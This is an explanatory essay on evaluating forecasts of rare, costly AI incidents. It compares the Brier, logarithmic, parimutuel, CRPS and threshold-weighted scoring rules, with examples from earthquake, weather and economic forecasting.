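The last two columns show Accurate's average advantage divided by the standard deviation of the yearly score difference. For constant forecasts, this ratio is the distance between the true frequency (10 per 10,000) and the flipping point, divided by the standard deviation of a single outcome. A rule can therefore separate two forecasters better only if its flipping point is further from the true frequency. The logarithmic score has lower flipping points than the Brier score, so it separates Accurate from Low better but Accurate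 from High less well.

With 10,000 system-years of data, the Brier score ranks Accurate ahead of Low if there are at least six incidents, and the logarithmic score does so if there are at least four. If Accurate is right, we expect ten incidents, and the chance of wrongly ranking Low first is about 7% under the Brier score and 1% under the logarithmic score. But if Low is right, we expect one incident, and the chance of wrongly ranking Accurate first is 0.06% under the Brier score and 1.9% under the logarithmic score.

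The logarithmic score has the smaller total error here, about 3% against 7%. It favors the forecaster who gave the observed data the higher probability. If one of the two forecasters is exactly right, choosing this way gives the smallest possible sum of the two error rates, by a standard result in hypothesis testing. This is a good reason to prefer the logarithmic score, but a limited one, because usually neither forecaster is exactly right, and an evaluator may care much more about one error than the other.

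### Pooling common and rare questions

The choice of scoring rule matters more when an average includes questions with very different probabilities, because the rule then also determines how much each kind of question counts toward the average.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 50 coin tosses and 50 events that each have a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses. Another knows only the 5% frequency of the rare events but improves the average Brier score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15. The second forecaster gets the better overall score, about 0.1 against 0.125, because perfect foresight about the rare events improves the average score on those questions by only 0.0475.

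The logarithmic score narrows that gap but does not close it. If the second forecaster gives well-calibrated forecasts of about 18% and 82% on the coin tosses, the second forecaster's overall logarithmic score is 0.338 and the first forecaster's is 0.347. The second forecaster's lead shrinks from 21% under the Brier score to less than 3%.

The difference between the rules is much larger for rarer events. Suppose Accurate and Low each answer one question about the AI incident and one about a fair coin, and Low gives the coin exactly 50%. Under the Brier score, Accurate does worse on average after giving the coin 50.1%, because an error of a tenth of a percentage point on the coin outweighs Low's tenfold error on the incident. Under the logarithmic score, Accurate stays ahead on average with a coin forecast as high as 52.6%. This margin shrinks as coin questions are added, and with 100 of them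 for each incident question, Accurate must forecast every coin to within about a quarter of a percentage point to stay ahead.

Forecasts of numerical quantities show a similar pattern. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) compares normal distributions with different spreads and finds that the continuous ranked probability score, a sum of Brier scores, penalises errors more where the outcome is more uncertain. The logarithmic score treats narrow and wide distributions symmetrically. Neither weighting is correct in itself, so an evaluator interested in rare incidents should average their scores separately from those for ordinary questions, whichever rule is in use.

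### A test on earthquake forecasts

Seismologists have worked on the same problem for longer. They divide a region into a grid and forecast the probability of at least one strong earthquake in each cell, and nearly every cell has none. In their examples, Serafini and colleagues use a true probability of 0.001, the same as Accurate's 1 in 1,000. This is comparable to an estimate for the area around L'Aquila, Italy, made shortly before its 2009 earthquake.

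In one calculation, Serafini and colleagues compared a forecast of 0.001 for each of 10,000 cells with a forecast a third as high. They computed a confidence interval for the true frequency, converted it to an interval for the expected score difference, and declared a winner only if that interval excluded zero. The table gives the probability of each result.

| Which forecast is true | Rule | Picks the right one | Picks the wrong one | No verdict |
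|---|---|---|---|---|
| The higher | Brier | 0.21 | 0.0005 | 0.79 |
| The higher | Logarithmic | 0.30 | 0.0005 | 0.70 |
| The lower | Brier | 0.15 | Almost zero | 0.85 |
| The lower | Logarithmic | 0.15 | Almost zero | 0.85 |

When the higher forecast is true, the logarithmic score's advantage comes entirely from one possible earthquake count, exactly 12 active cells. The higher forecast is declared the winner with at least 12 active cells under the logarithmic score and at least 13 under the Brier score. With exactly 12, the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency starts at 6.2 per 10,000, just above the frequency at which the logarithmic ranking flips (6.1) and just below the one for the Brier score (6.7). The chance of exactly 12 active cells is about 9%, which is the difference between the chances of declaring the higher forecast the winner under the Brier score (0.21) and the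 logarithmic score (0.30).

With 5,000 cells, Serafini and colleagues found no difference between the logarithmic and Brier scores. With 20,000, the logarithmic score favored one forecast more often than the Brier score did when the higher forecast was true, and less often when the lower one was true, as expected from the flipping points. With 10,000 cells, both scores usually favored neither forecast, even though one was three times the other.

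They then gave each cell its own probability, using a five-year earthquake forecast for 8,993 cells covering Italy. They treated this forecast as the truth and compared it with copies in which they had multiplied every probability by a constant. The Brier score ranked a copy with probabilities 1,000 times too low above one with probabilities four times too high, while the logarithmic score ranked them the other way round. In one comparison the expected score difference was about 120 times as large under the logarithmic score, but that ratio mostly reflects the scores' different units.

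When probabilities vary between cells, the exact method for calculating confidence intervals no longer works, and a common substitute assumes that the average score difference is normally distributed. Serafini and colleagues concluded that this approximation was reliable enough for the logarithmic score but not for the Brier score. An evaluator who runs a standard test on Brier scores for rare events could therefore get a misleading result as well as a small score difference.

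### The parimutuel gambling score

Seismologists also tried a third rule, the parimutuel gambling score, which treats forecasters as gamblers who bet against each other in every cell. Its attraction was that it could compare different kinds of forecast and cope with forecasters who skipped some cells. If m is the average of all the forecasts for a cell, a forecaster who said q receives

- q/m − 1 if an earthquake happens, and
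- (1 − q)/(1 − m) − 1 if it does not.

These are rewards, so here higher is better. They add up to zero across the forecasters, and each forecaster's reward depends on the others' forecasts.

Serafini and colleagues proved that the score is improper in general. If the true probability is p, a forecaster's expected reward is

(q − m)(p − m) / (m(1 − m)).

With two forecasters, this favors whichever is closer to p, and the ranking matches the Brier score on average. With three or more, forecasters do well by being on the correct side of the average, and they can gain by going past p. If the average is too high, for example, a forecast below p can score better than p itself. The range of false forecasts that beat p grows with the number of competitors.

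The four forecasters of AI incidents show how serious this problem can be. Their average forecast is about 28 in 10,000, well above the true 10 in 10,000, because High's forecast raises it. Never then has the highest expected reward, followed by Low, Accurate and High. If High drops out, the average falls to less than 4 in 10,000 and the order of the other three reverses, with Accurate first and Never last.

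Using the gambling score to compare each forecaster with a fixed reference doesn't solve the problem. In the test with 10,000 cells, Serafini and colleagues used a reference forecast five times the higher of the two forecasts being compared. When the higher forecast was true, the score picked the lower one with probability 0.33 and the higher one almost never. Researchers had already used the score to evaluate earthquake forecasts for Italy and the world, and as one of three scores for weighting the models behind a new Italian hazard map. Serafini and colleagues advise these researchers to reconsider rankings obtained this way.

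### Infinite penalties

The main objection to the logarithmic score is that its penalties have no upper limit. Serafini and colleagues note that a forecaster who gives one cell a probability of zero gets the worst possible score if an earthquake strikes there, even if the forecast is right in every other cell. Even without a zero, one event can dominate the total score. If a forecaster gives an event a one-in-a-trillion chance and it happens, the penalty is 27.6, about the same as the total for 40 coin tosses forecast at 50%.

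Forecasts of exactly zero are common enough for this to matter. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), which ranks people on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open by Brier score, notes that forecasts of 0 and 1 are "not uncommon" and would need adjusting before taking logarithms. MacKay's mathematics department switched its football prediction tournaments to the logarithmic score after 2014. Near the end, some players gave a single result a probability of 1, were wrong, and finished with an infinitely bad score.

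MacKay replies that an infinite penalty is sometimes accurate, because a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome goes bankrupt. Jewson likewise thinks that forecasts of complete certainty deserve the worst score, since nobody can be completely certain. Serafini and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic score may suit alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and that the Brier score may suit tasks such as weighting several models in a combined forecast, where one failure should not eliminate a model.

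The complaint that one case decides the ranking also applies to the Brier score when events are rare. When Accurate is compared with Low, one incident outweighs 1,817 years without one under the Brier score and 2,557 under the logarithmic score. Any proper rule must give a rare incident that kind of influence, because otherwise forecasters would score best by ignoring the risk. The logarithmic score is unusual only in how it treats forecasts at or extremely close to zero.

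Errors in the recorded outcomes are a more serious problem. Paleka and colleagues show that if some questions resolve wrongly at random, forecasters can improve their expected logarithmic score by keeping their forecasts away from 0 and 1. In their example, true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 1% of questions resolve wrongly. Forecasters then improve their expected score by reporting nothing below about 2% or above about 98%. The paper cites an error rate of 1% to 5% for one automated method of resolving questions.

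When incidents are rare, labeling errors distort both scores. If 1% of system-years carry the wrong label, a 1-in-1,000 incident will appear in the record about 1.1% of the time. A proper rule rewards forecasters for predicting the record, so High beats Accurate under either score. The logarithmic score is somewhat more sensitive to these errors, since an error rate of about 0.3% is enough to put High first, compared with 0.45% for the Brier score. Checking every recorded incident by hand would improve the ranking more than changing the rule.

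### Caps on the penalty

The common fix is to set a minimum probability before taking logarithms, which caps the penalty. Researchers choose very different minimums:

- *RCProb* (2026), a paper on classification models, uses one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). It also reports the Brier score, which needs no minimum.
- *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses one in a million, again with the Brier score and another bounded rule for comparison.
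- Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, who train language models to forecast events, use 1 in 1,000 for the logarithmic version of their training reward. Their main experiments use the Brier score.

The choice of minimum probability can determine the ranking. The table shows expected logarithmic scores, multiplied by 1,000, after applying each minimum to the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened.

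| Minimum probability | Accurate | Low | Never | High | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 9.3 | Infinite | 14.6 | Accurate, Low, High, Never |
| One in a quadrillion | 7.9 | 9.3 | 34.5 | 14.6 | Accurate, Low, High, Never |
| One in a million | 7.9 | 9.3 | 13.8 | 14.6 | Accurate, Low, Never, High |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 14.6 | Never, Low, Accurate, High |

High falls behind Never once the minimum exceeds about 1 in 2.3 million. At a minimum of 1 in 1,000, all the others rank behind Never, and the logarithmic score produces the same wrong order as absolute error.

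Ye and colleagues prove why this happens. Suppose the true probability is below the minimum. If the event happens, a truthful forecaster and one who said zero get the same capped penalty. If it doesn't happen, the truthful forecaster gets a small penalty for having given the event some chance, and the other gets none. Reporting zero therefore never scores worse and usually scores better, so the capped score is no longer proper.

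The effect of the minimum also depends on how the evaluator applies it. *AlphaBet* and *RCProb* apply it to the probability of the outcome that occurred. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* describes applying it to the forecast instead, so any forecast below one in a million is scored as one in a million whether or not the event occurs. A forecaster then gains nothing by saying zero rather than the true probability. The score is still proper, but not strictly proper, because all forecasts below the minimum get the same score. With a minimum of 1 in 1,000, for example, Accurate, Low and Never would tie.

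A cap is therefore safest when the evaluator applies it to the forecasts and sets it far below any probability in dispute. Even then, the cap determines how much more the score penalizes ruling out an incident than exaggerating its probability. MacKay mentions a simpler option, Cromwell's rule, which forbids forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. Never would then have to give a probability above 0, so the evaluator would no longer have to choose one.

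## Why not judge forecasters only on the incidents that happened?

Never looks perfect only because most years are quiet, but dropping those years would reward forecasters for overpredicting. As we saw, both the Brier score and the logarithmic score rank High first in years with an incident. A fifth forecaster, who predicts a certain $1 billion loss for every system in every year, would beat all four with a perfect score. More data wouldn't help, because the average would still leave out the years that show this forecaster to be wrong.

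If people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, forecasters do best by always predicting one. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. People often judge forecasts this way in public debate. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, much of the attention went to economists who had predicted it. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. An earthquake can happen even when a forecast correctly gave it a low probability, so one earthquake can't show whether the forecast was correct.

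Worse forecasters may even get more attention. Lerch and colleagues cite a 2005 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which the experts who received more media attention made less accurate predictions. They also cite Denrell and Fang's 2010 study of economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal*, in which those who best predicted extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall.

### An exaggerated forecast that wins on the extremes

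Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. The outcomes followed a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and the noise made up two-thirds of the variance. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it. The unconditional forecaster knew only the long-run average and always reported zero. The extremist knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast.

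| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, largest 5% | Logarithmic score, all cases | Logarithmic score, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist's mean squared error is ten times the perfect forecaster's over all cases, but it is the lower of the two on the largest 5% of outcomes. The logarithmic score, which uses each forecaster's full distribution, shows the same reversal, so a better scoring rule doesn't correct for scoring only the largest outcomes.

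The extremist wins because large outcomes are usually due in part to unforeseeable noise. Outcomes in the top 5% average about 2.06. For those cases, the perfect forecasts average 0.69, about 1.4 too low, while the extremist's average 3.19, about 1.1 too high.

When Lerch and colleagues reduced the noise enough, the extremist lost even on the largest outcomes, and they conclude that the dilemma arises where predictability is weak. Under squared error, adding 2.5 improves the score on the top 5% of outcomes only if noise makes up more than about 61% of the variance. Smaller exaggerations can help at lower noise levels. Even if noise made up only 10% of the variance, adding anything up to 0.4 would improve that score. AI incidents are probably far less predictable than that. In the earlier example where one system in ten was dangerous, knowing exactly which systems were dangerous explained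 less than 1% of the variance.

The same paper reports a reversal in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models that forecast US economic growth and inflation for each quarter from 1985 to mid-2011, one and four quarters ahead. Over all quarters, a model that predicts each series from its own past and lets its volatility change over time did best on both the CRPS and the logarithmic score. They then kept only about a tenth of the quarters, those with the weakest growth or the highest inflation. For growth, a simpler model with constant volatility now came first on both scores at both horizons. For inflation, the model that had won over all quarters fell to third in all four of these comparisons, and a constant-volatility model that also used unemployment and interest rates came first in three.

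On the high-inflation quarters, all four models also appeared to forecast better four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead, which is hard to believe. Each restricted sample has only about 11 quarters, so chance may explain part of the new ranking. The constant-volatility models tended to give wider ranges, which is probably an advantage when only extreme quarters are scored.

The choice of cases also affects how current weather models rank. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the record heat, cold and wind that occurred in 2022, the physics-based model generally beat the three AI models. Under a measure that also counted false alarms, it did considerably worse than all three at longer lead times. About 65% of its forecasts of record heat were false alarms, compared with 29% for Aurora, one of the AI models. But Aurora missed 73% of the heat records, compared with 47% for the physics-based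 model. The second measure can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, so its ranking isn't conclusive either.

### The forecast that an outcome weight rewards

Dropping the quiet cases is the same as multiplying each score by a weight of 1 for a disaster and 0 for anything else. We have already seen that weights based on the outcome distort forecasts scored by squared error, and other proper scores have the same problem. Suppose a forecaster believes that the loss has density g, and the evaluator multiplies a proper score S₀ by a weight w(y). If she reports the density f, her expected penalty is

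∫ w(y) g(y) S₀(f, y) dy.

Apart from a constant factor, this is the expected value of S₀ in a world where losses follow w(y)g(y) instead of g(y). Because S₀ is proper, her best report is the distribution for that other world, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1:

f(y) = w(y)g(y) / ∫ w(z)g(z) dz.

The forecaster believes g but expects a better score from reporting f, so the weighted score is improper. For a yes-or-no event, the probability with the best expected score rises to 100% as the weight on years without an incident falls to zero.

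When losses vary in size, weighting cases by their outcomes distorts both the reported chance of a loss and its reported size. In the heavy-tailed version of the running example, an incident costs $1 billion on average. If the evaluator scores only losses above $1 billion, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting that every system is certain to lose more than $1 billion every year, with an average loss of $3 billion. That average is 3,000 times the true expected loss. Proper scores that emphasize severe losses avoid this distortion by scoring every case and weighting the loss thresholds within the score.

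### Choosing cases by forecast

An evaluator could instead choose cases by what the forecasters predicted. This is a sound way to check one forecaster's calibration. If she is well calibrated, about 1 in 100 of the systems she gave a 1-in-100 chance of an incident should have one. Choosing cases this way is riskier for comparing rival forecasters.

Taggart illustrates the risk with an imaginary weather agency that runs two systems for forecasting hourly rainfall. System A is automated and cheap. System B costs more, and its team sees A's forecast before issuing its own. Their squared errors are about the same overall, but B's team claims to do better on heavy rain. The agency will shut B down unless it clearly beats A on heavy rain over the next 12 months. It considers four ways of choosing which hours to score, and each lets one of the teams game the comparison.

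| Hours scored | Strategy that pays |
|---|---|
| Observed rain is at least 20 mm | B forecasts the average it would expect if rain reached 20 mm, however unlikely that is |
| Either forecast is at least 20 mm | B raises its forecast to 20 mm when it expects that to beat A |
| Either forecast or the observed rain is at least 20 mm | B does the same, and forecasts 19.9 mm in other hours when both honest forecasts are below 20 mm |
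| A's forecast is at least 20 mm | A never forecasts more than 19.9 mm |

Suppose A forecasts 8 mm and B's team expects 16 mm. Under the second option, the hour is left out of the comparison if B's team forecasts honestly. By forecasting 20 mm instead, the team brings the hour in and expects to win it, since 20 is closer to 16 than 8 is. Under the third option, the agency ignores the hour if it stays below 20 mm, so a forecast of 19.9 mm would not hurt B's score in that case. The fourth option gives B's team no reason to misreport, but A's team can ensure that no hour qualifies, which leaves B's team no chance to show how good B's forecasts are.

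Similar problems could arise with AI. If a regulator scored forecasts only for systems that at least one forecaster had flagged as dangerous, forecasters could flag extra systems on which they expected to beat their rivals. If it scored forecasts only for systems that developers had rated as high-risk, a developer could keep its system out of the scoring by rating it just below the high-risk threshold. Taggart proposes scoring every case with a function that is consistent for the mean and emphasizes the extremes.

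### The deployments missing from incident databases

AI incident databases select cases by outcome. They include systems that caused harm but leave out the many that ran all year without trouble. Some also include near misses or hazards, but something went wrong in those cases too. Scoring forecasters only on the entries would therefore favor the extremist again.

Suppose the four forecasters cover 10,000 system-years, and ten incidents occur, as Accurate expects. The table splits each forecaster's total logarithmic score into two parts.

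| Forecaster | Penalty from the ten incidents | Penalty from the 9,990 quiet system-years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 69.1 | 10.0 | 79.1 |
| Low | 92.1 | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| High | 46.1 | 100.4 | 146.5 |
| Never | Infinite | 0 | Infinite |

An evaluator with only the database would see only the first column of penalties and rank High first. For small probabilities, the second column is close to the total number of incidents each forecaster expected. High expected 100, and the database has no record of the 90 that didn't happen.

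To include the cases without incidents, the evaluator needs a denominator, which is a list of all the deployments that could have had an incident. The evaluator draws up this list before anyone knows the outcomes, with a forecast for each deployment, and later records what happened. The unit has to match the forecasts, and could be a system-year, as here, a mile driven, or a conversation with a user. If each forecaster gives every system the same probability, the total number of system-years is enough. If the probabilities vary, the evaluator also needs the forecasts for the systems that caused no harm.

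Leaving out some of the quiet system-years can still produce the wrong ranking. If the evaluator finds all ten incidents but only a quarter of the quiet system-years, High scores narrowly better than Accurate. A random sample of quiet deployments would work if the evaluator knew what fraction it covered. With a 1-in-10 sample, each sampled quiet system-year would count ten times. Unreported incidents also distort the comparison, in the opposite direction.

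### Yes-or-no warnings

Cases without an event are also essential for judging forecasters who give only a warning or no warning. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, describe an example from 1884. John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He predicted no tornado 2,703 times and was wrong 23 times. Overall, 96.6% of his predictions were correct, but he would have reached 98.2% by never predicting a tornado. Judging him only on the 51 tornadoes that occurred has the opposite fault, because always predicting a tornado would earn a perfect score.

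Finley did have skill. If he had issued his 100 tornado predictions at random, he would have expected fewer than two to come true. But that calculation requires the number of occasions without a tornado, and Ebert and Milne point out that if that number is unknown, a comparison with chance is doubtful or impossible.

They recommend the Peirce skill score, which is the hit rate (the share of events that had a warning) minus the false-alarm rate (the share of non-events that had one). Finley's forecasts score 0.52, while always or never forecasting an event scores zero. But this score also becomes uninformative as events get rarer. In *Extremal Dependence Indices*, Ferro and Stephenson (2011) examined 6,266 six-hour rainfall forecasts for a site in Scotland. As they raised the threshold for heavy rain, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both fell toward zero, so the Peirce score must too.

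An earlier measure, the extreme dependency score, avoided this problem but ignored false alarms, so a forecaster could get a perfect score by always issuing a warning. Ferro and Stephenson proposed a replacement that includes them. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the extremal dependence index is

EDI = (log F − log H) / (log F + log H).

The index measures how quickly the hit rate falls as events become rarer. Random warnings score about zero, and the maximum is 1. Suppose a forecaster issues as many warnings as there are events, and catches 10% of events that happen 1 time in 100 but only 1% of those that happen 1 time in 10,000. The Peirce score falls from 0.09 to 0.01, while the index stays at about one-third. In the Scottish data, the index settled near two-thirds for the heaviest rain. A symmetric version adds terms in log(1 − F) and log(1 − H), so that swapping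 the labels "event" and "non-event" doesn't change the score.

The indices leave out several things that matter for AI incidents. Ferro and Stephenson say that evaluators should first adjust the warning threshold so that the number of warnings equals the number of events. This removes any tendency to warn too often or too rarely, so evaluators have to report that tendency separately. The indices also can't compare the four forecasters in the running example, because each assigns the same probability to every system, so no threshold could select some systems and not others.

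For very rare events, the indices are also a poor measure of the overall level of success. One forecaster could catch twice as many incidents as another at every level of rarity, and their indices would still approach the same limit. The indices also don't distinguish a missed $1 billion loss from a missed $100 billion loss. Calculating the false-alarm rate still requires counting deployments without an incident.

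They also need a fair number of events. *Verification of extreme events in numerical weather prediction* (Haiden, 2014) suggests using the symmetric index for events that occur once or twice a year. That is at least 100 times as often as an incident with a 1-in-100 chance of happening each year.

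## How can a predicted range of losses be scored with weight on the severe end?

A yes-or-no forecast, like a yes-or-no warning, leaves out how bad the incident would be. This doesn't matter if every incident costs $1 billion, but when costs vary, two forecasters can agree on the chance of a severe incident and still expect very different amounts of damage.

### Accurate probabilities and accurate losses

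A well-known critic of yes-or-no forecasts is a former options trader, Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, who argues that researchers often use the probability of an event as a stand-in for the harm to expect from it. For losses above a threshold K, the stand-in is K multiplied by the chance of exceeding K. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write out what this misses:

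expected loss from events above K = K × P(loss > K) + ∫ P(loss > z) dz, with the integral running over all z above K.

For a normal distribution, the second term is small, adding about 9% at a threshold that outcomes exceed 1 time in 1,000. For a Pareto distribution, the total is α/(α − 1) times the first term, however high the threshold. This multiple is 3 for α = 1.5 and 11 for α = 1.1.

Suppose two forecasters each give a system a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a loss above $1 billion, but one believes α is 3 and the other believes it is 1.1. The first expects such losses to cost $150,000 a year on average, and the second expects $1.1 million. They will always get the same score on the question "will the loss exceed $1 billion?"

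The probability of a large loss can fall even as the expected loss from such events rises. In Taleb's example, a lognormal distribution keeps the same mean while its spread parameter rises from 1 to 3. The chance of an above-average outcome falls from 31% to 7%, but the share of the mean that comes from such outcomes rises from 69% to 93%. A forecaster who correctly reported only the falling probability would make the world seem safer.

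Taleb concludes that a good record on yes-or-no questions need not carry over to real exposures, and he uses this to criticize forecasting tournaments. Tetlock, the psychologist who ran the best-known tournaments, once agreed in part. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), he and Taleb wrote that real-world exposures are "poorly captured by binaries". They later fell out over the implications, and in 2022 Taleb and two co-authors called assessing extreme risks through tournaments a "masquerade".

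Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that this was never the aim. US intelligence agencies sponsored the tournaments to improve analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the organisers chose questions they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of resolving yes. Tetlock and his co-authors accept that a risk such as a war with millions of deaths calls for full distributions and a different scoring rule, and they name the logarithmic score. They also concede that their training methods probably help less as events get rarer. But they argue that nobody can avoid probabilities altogether, because a government can't prepare for every imaginable catastrophe and must judge how likely each one is when choosing among them.

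Taleb and colleagues replied that under a Pareto tail, a small error in a tiny probability becomes a large error in dollars, because the loss that has probability P of being exceeded is proportional to P^(−1/α). If the uncertainty about P follows a beta distribution with enough weight near zero, the expected size of that loss is infinite. This result requires that P can be arbitrarily close to zero. If a forecaster is sure that P lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the range of losses is finite, and with α = 1.5 the largest is about 22 times the smallest.

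Both sides therefore accept that one probability at one threshold is not enough for extreme risks. One possible remedy is to score the forecast at every threshold. The integral above depends only on the chances of exceeding each threshold, so a forecaster who gets all of those right also gets the expected loss right. Taleb objects that replicating an open-ended payoff with yes-or-no bets would take infinitely many bets. That is a problem for a betting market but not for a scoring rule, because a forecast distribution already gives a probability for every threshold.

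### The CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, uses all those answers. It adds up the Brier score over every threshold z:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of a loss of at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the actual loss y was at most z and 0 otherwise. Forecasting the true distribution gives the best expected Brier score at each threshold and therefore the best expected total, so the CRPS is proper. The CRPS is in dollars, and it equals the absolute error when a forecaster names a single loss with certainty.

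*Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19 through combinations of model predictions* (2020) gives an equivalent formula, which takes the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast, then subtracts half the average distance between two random draws from the forecast. This suits risk models, such as the one Murray and colleagues describe, that produce thousands of simulated losses but no formula for their distribution.

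When the size of the loss is fixed at L, the CRPS is L times the Brier score, so it adds no new information. Suppose a forecaster gives probability p to a loss of L and otherwise expects none. The forecast chance of exceeding a threshold is p for every threshold below L and zero above it. In a year without an incident, the Brier score is p² at each threshold below L, so the CRPS is L × p². In a year with an incident, the CRPS is L × (1 − p)².

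In the original running example, Accurate's expected CRPS is therefore $999,000 a year, Low's is $999,810, Never's is $1,000,000 and High's is $1,080,000. The percentage gaps between them are the same as under the Brier score. Even in a year with a $1 billion loss, Accurate's penalty is $998 million, only slightly less than Never's $1 billion. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes that the CRPS stays finite when a forecast gave the outcome no chance, which may seem lenient in some settings.

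Now let the cost of an incident follow the Pareto distribution used earlier, with α = 1.5, a minimum of $333 million and an average of $1 billion. The four forecasters keep their probabilities and all know this distribution of costs. Two others get the costs wrong:

- **Mild** gives the correct 1-in-1,000 chance of an incident but believes α is 3, which makes the average cost $500 million. Mild's chance that an incident costs more than $10 billion is 164 times too low.
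- **Offset** shares Mild's view of costs but gives a 1-in-500 chance of an incident. The two mistakes cancel, so Offset's expected loss is $1 million a year, which is correct.

Squared error on the expected loss always gives Offset and Accurate the same score. Their expected CRPS differs only slightly, with Accurate's at $999,500 a year and Offset's $386 higher.

The heavy tail gives the loss infinite variance, but these scores are still finite because the CRPS needs only a finite mean.

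### Weights on thresholds

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, put a weight inside the integral:

threshold-weighted CRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

The evaluator sets a weight for each threshold z in advance, regardless of the outcome y, and scores every case, including those without severe losses. At each threshold, the score is a Brier score multiplied by a constant, so forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Weights that depend on the outcome lack this property, so they reward exaggeration.

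The simplest weight is 1 above some loss r and 0 below it. Threshold weighting is equivalent to transforming the forecast and the outcome and then computing the ordinary CRPS, according to *Weighted scoring rules* in the documentation for the scoringrules software package. With this weight, the transformation replaces every loss below r with r. Taggart points out that if the weights for several bands of loss add up to 1 everywhere, the weighted scores add up to the ordinary CRPS. An evaluator can therefore report how much of the total comes from each band.

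If the loss is fixed at L, putting the weight on thresholds above r multiplies every forecaster's score by (L − r)/L, so their relative scores stay the same. If the loss varies, the weight changes which mistakes matter. The table shows, per system-year, Accurate's expected score and how much higher each rival's is.

| | All thresholds | Above $1 billion | Above $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate's score | $999,500 | $384,900 | $121,700 |
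| Low's extra penalty | $405 | $15.00 | $0.150 |
| Never's | $500 | $18.50 | $0.185 |
| High's | $40,500 | $1,500 | $15.00 |
| Mild's | $43 | $14.70 | $0.184 |
| Offset's | $386 | $11.50 | $0.183 |

Under the ordinary CRPS, Mild's mistake about costs adds little to its penalty, and Low's extra penalty is nine times as large as Mild's. If only thresholds above $10 billion count, Mild scores worse than Low and almost as badly as Never. This is fair, because Mild gives almost no probability to losses of that size. Mild and Low switch places when the cutoff is about $1.06 billion.

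But the extra penalties shrink faster than the scores when only higher thresholds count. Never's extra penalty is 0.05% of Accurate's score over all thresholds, 0.005% above $1 billion and 0.00015% above $10 billion. This happens because events beyond a higher threshold are rarer, and the Brier score is worse at separating forecasts of rarer events. Threshold weighting puts more emphasis on severe losses but doesn't fix this problem.

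Making the weight rise with the loss, in proportion to z, does not solve this problem when α = 1.5. A loss of y then adds roughly y²/2 to the score, so every forecaster's expected score is infinite, as it was under squared error.

Biegert and colleagues applied threshold weighting to the weather models described earlier. Because those models issue single numbers, they first used each model's record of forecasts and outcomes to convert its forecasts into distributions. The physics-based model had generally scored best when only record-breaking events counted, but it no longer did so consistently under the threshold-weighted CRPS. Aurora scored best for record heat ten days ahead. The conversion removes each model's tendency to predict too many or too few records, so this comparison measures how much information the forecasts contain, not whether a user could rely on them without correction.

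For single-number forecasts, Taggart derives a version of squared error that emphasizes values above a threshold a and is still consistent for the mean. It works for rainfall, where forecasts often exceed the threshold. If a forecast x is below a, the score is (y − a)² when the outcome y exceeds a and zero otherwise, so it doesn't depend on x. In the running example, no forecast of the expected loss is above $10 million, so all the forecasters tie under any threshold higher than that.

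### Conditional and censored likelihood

The logarithmic score can also be weighted, and *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails* (Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk, 2011) proposes two ways to do it. Here, f(y) is the forecast density at the actual loss y, and P is the forecast chance of a loss above r.

| | Loss above r | Loss of r or less |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional likelihood score | −log(f(y)/P) | 0 |
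| Censored likelihood score | −log f(y) | −log(1 − P) |

Quiet years contribute nothing to the conditional score, but forecasters still can't gain by exaggerating the chance of a disaster. Dividing by P, the forecast probability that the loss exceeds r, turns the forecast into a distribution of losses given that the loss exceeds r. The outcomes that count come from the true version of that distribution, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. But P then has no effect on the score. Accurate, Low and High would always tie, because they differ only in how often they expect an incident.

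The censored score keeps the information about how often severe losses occur. It treats all losses of r or less as one outcome, "not severe", and applies the ordinary logarithmic score to the resulting data. It is proper because the logarithmic score is. Diks and colleagues make the same point with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between two distributions and is never negative, reaching zero when they match. The expected extra penalty under each score is a divergence between weighted versions of the forecast and the truth, so no forecast can beat the truth on average.

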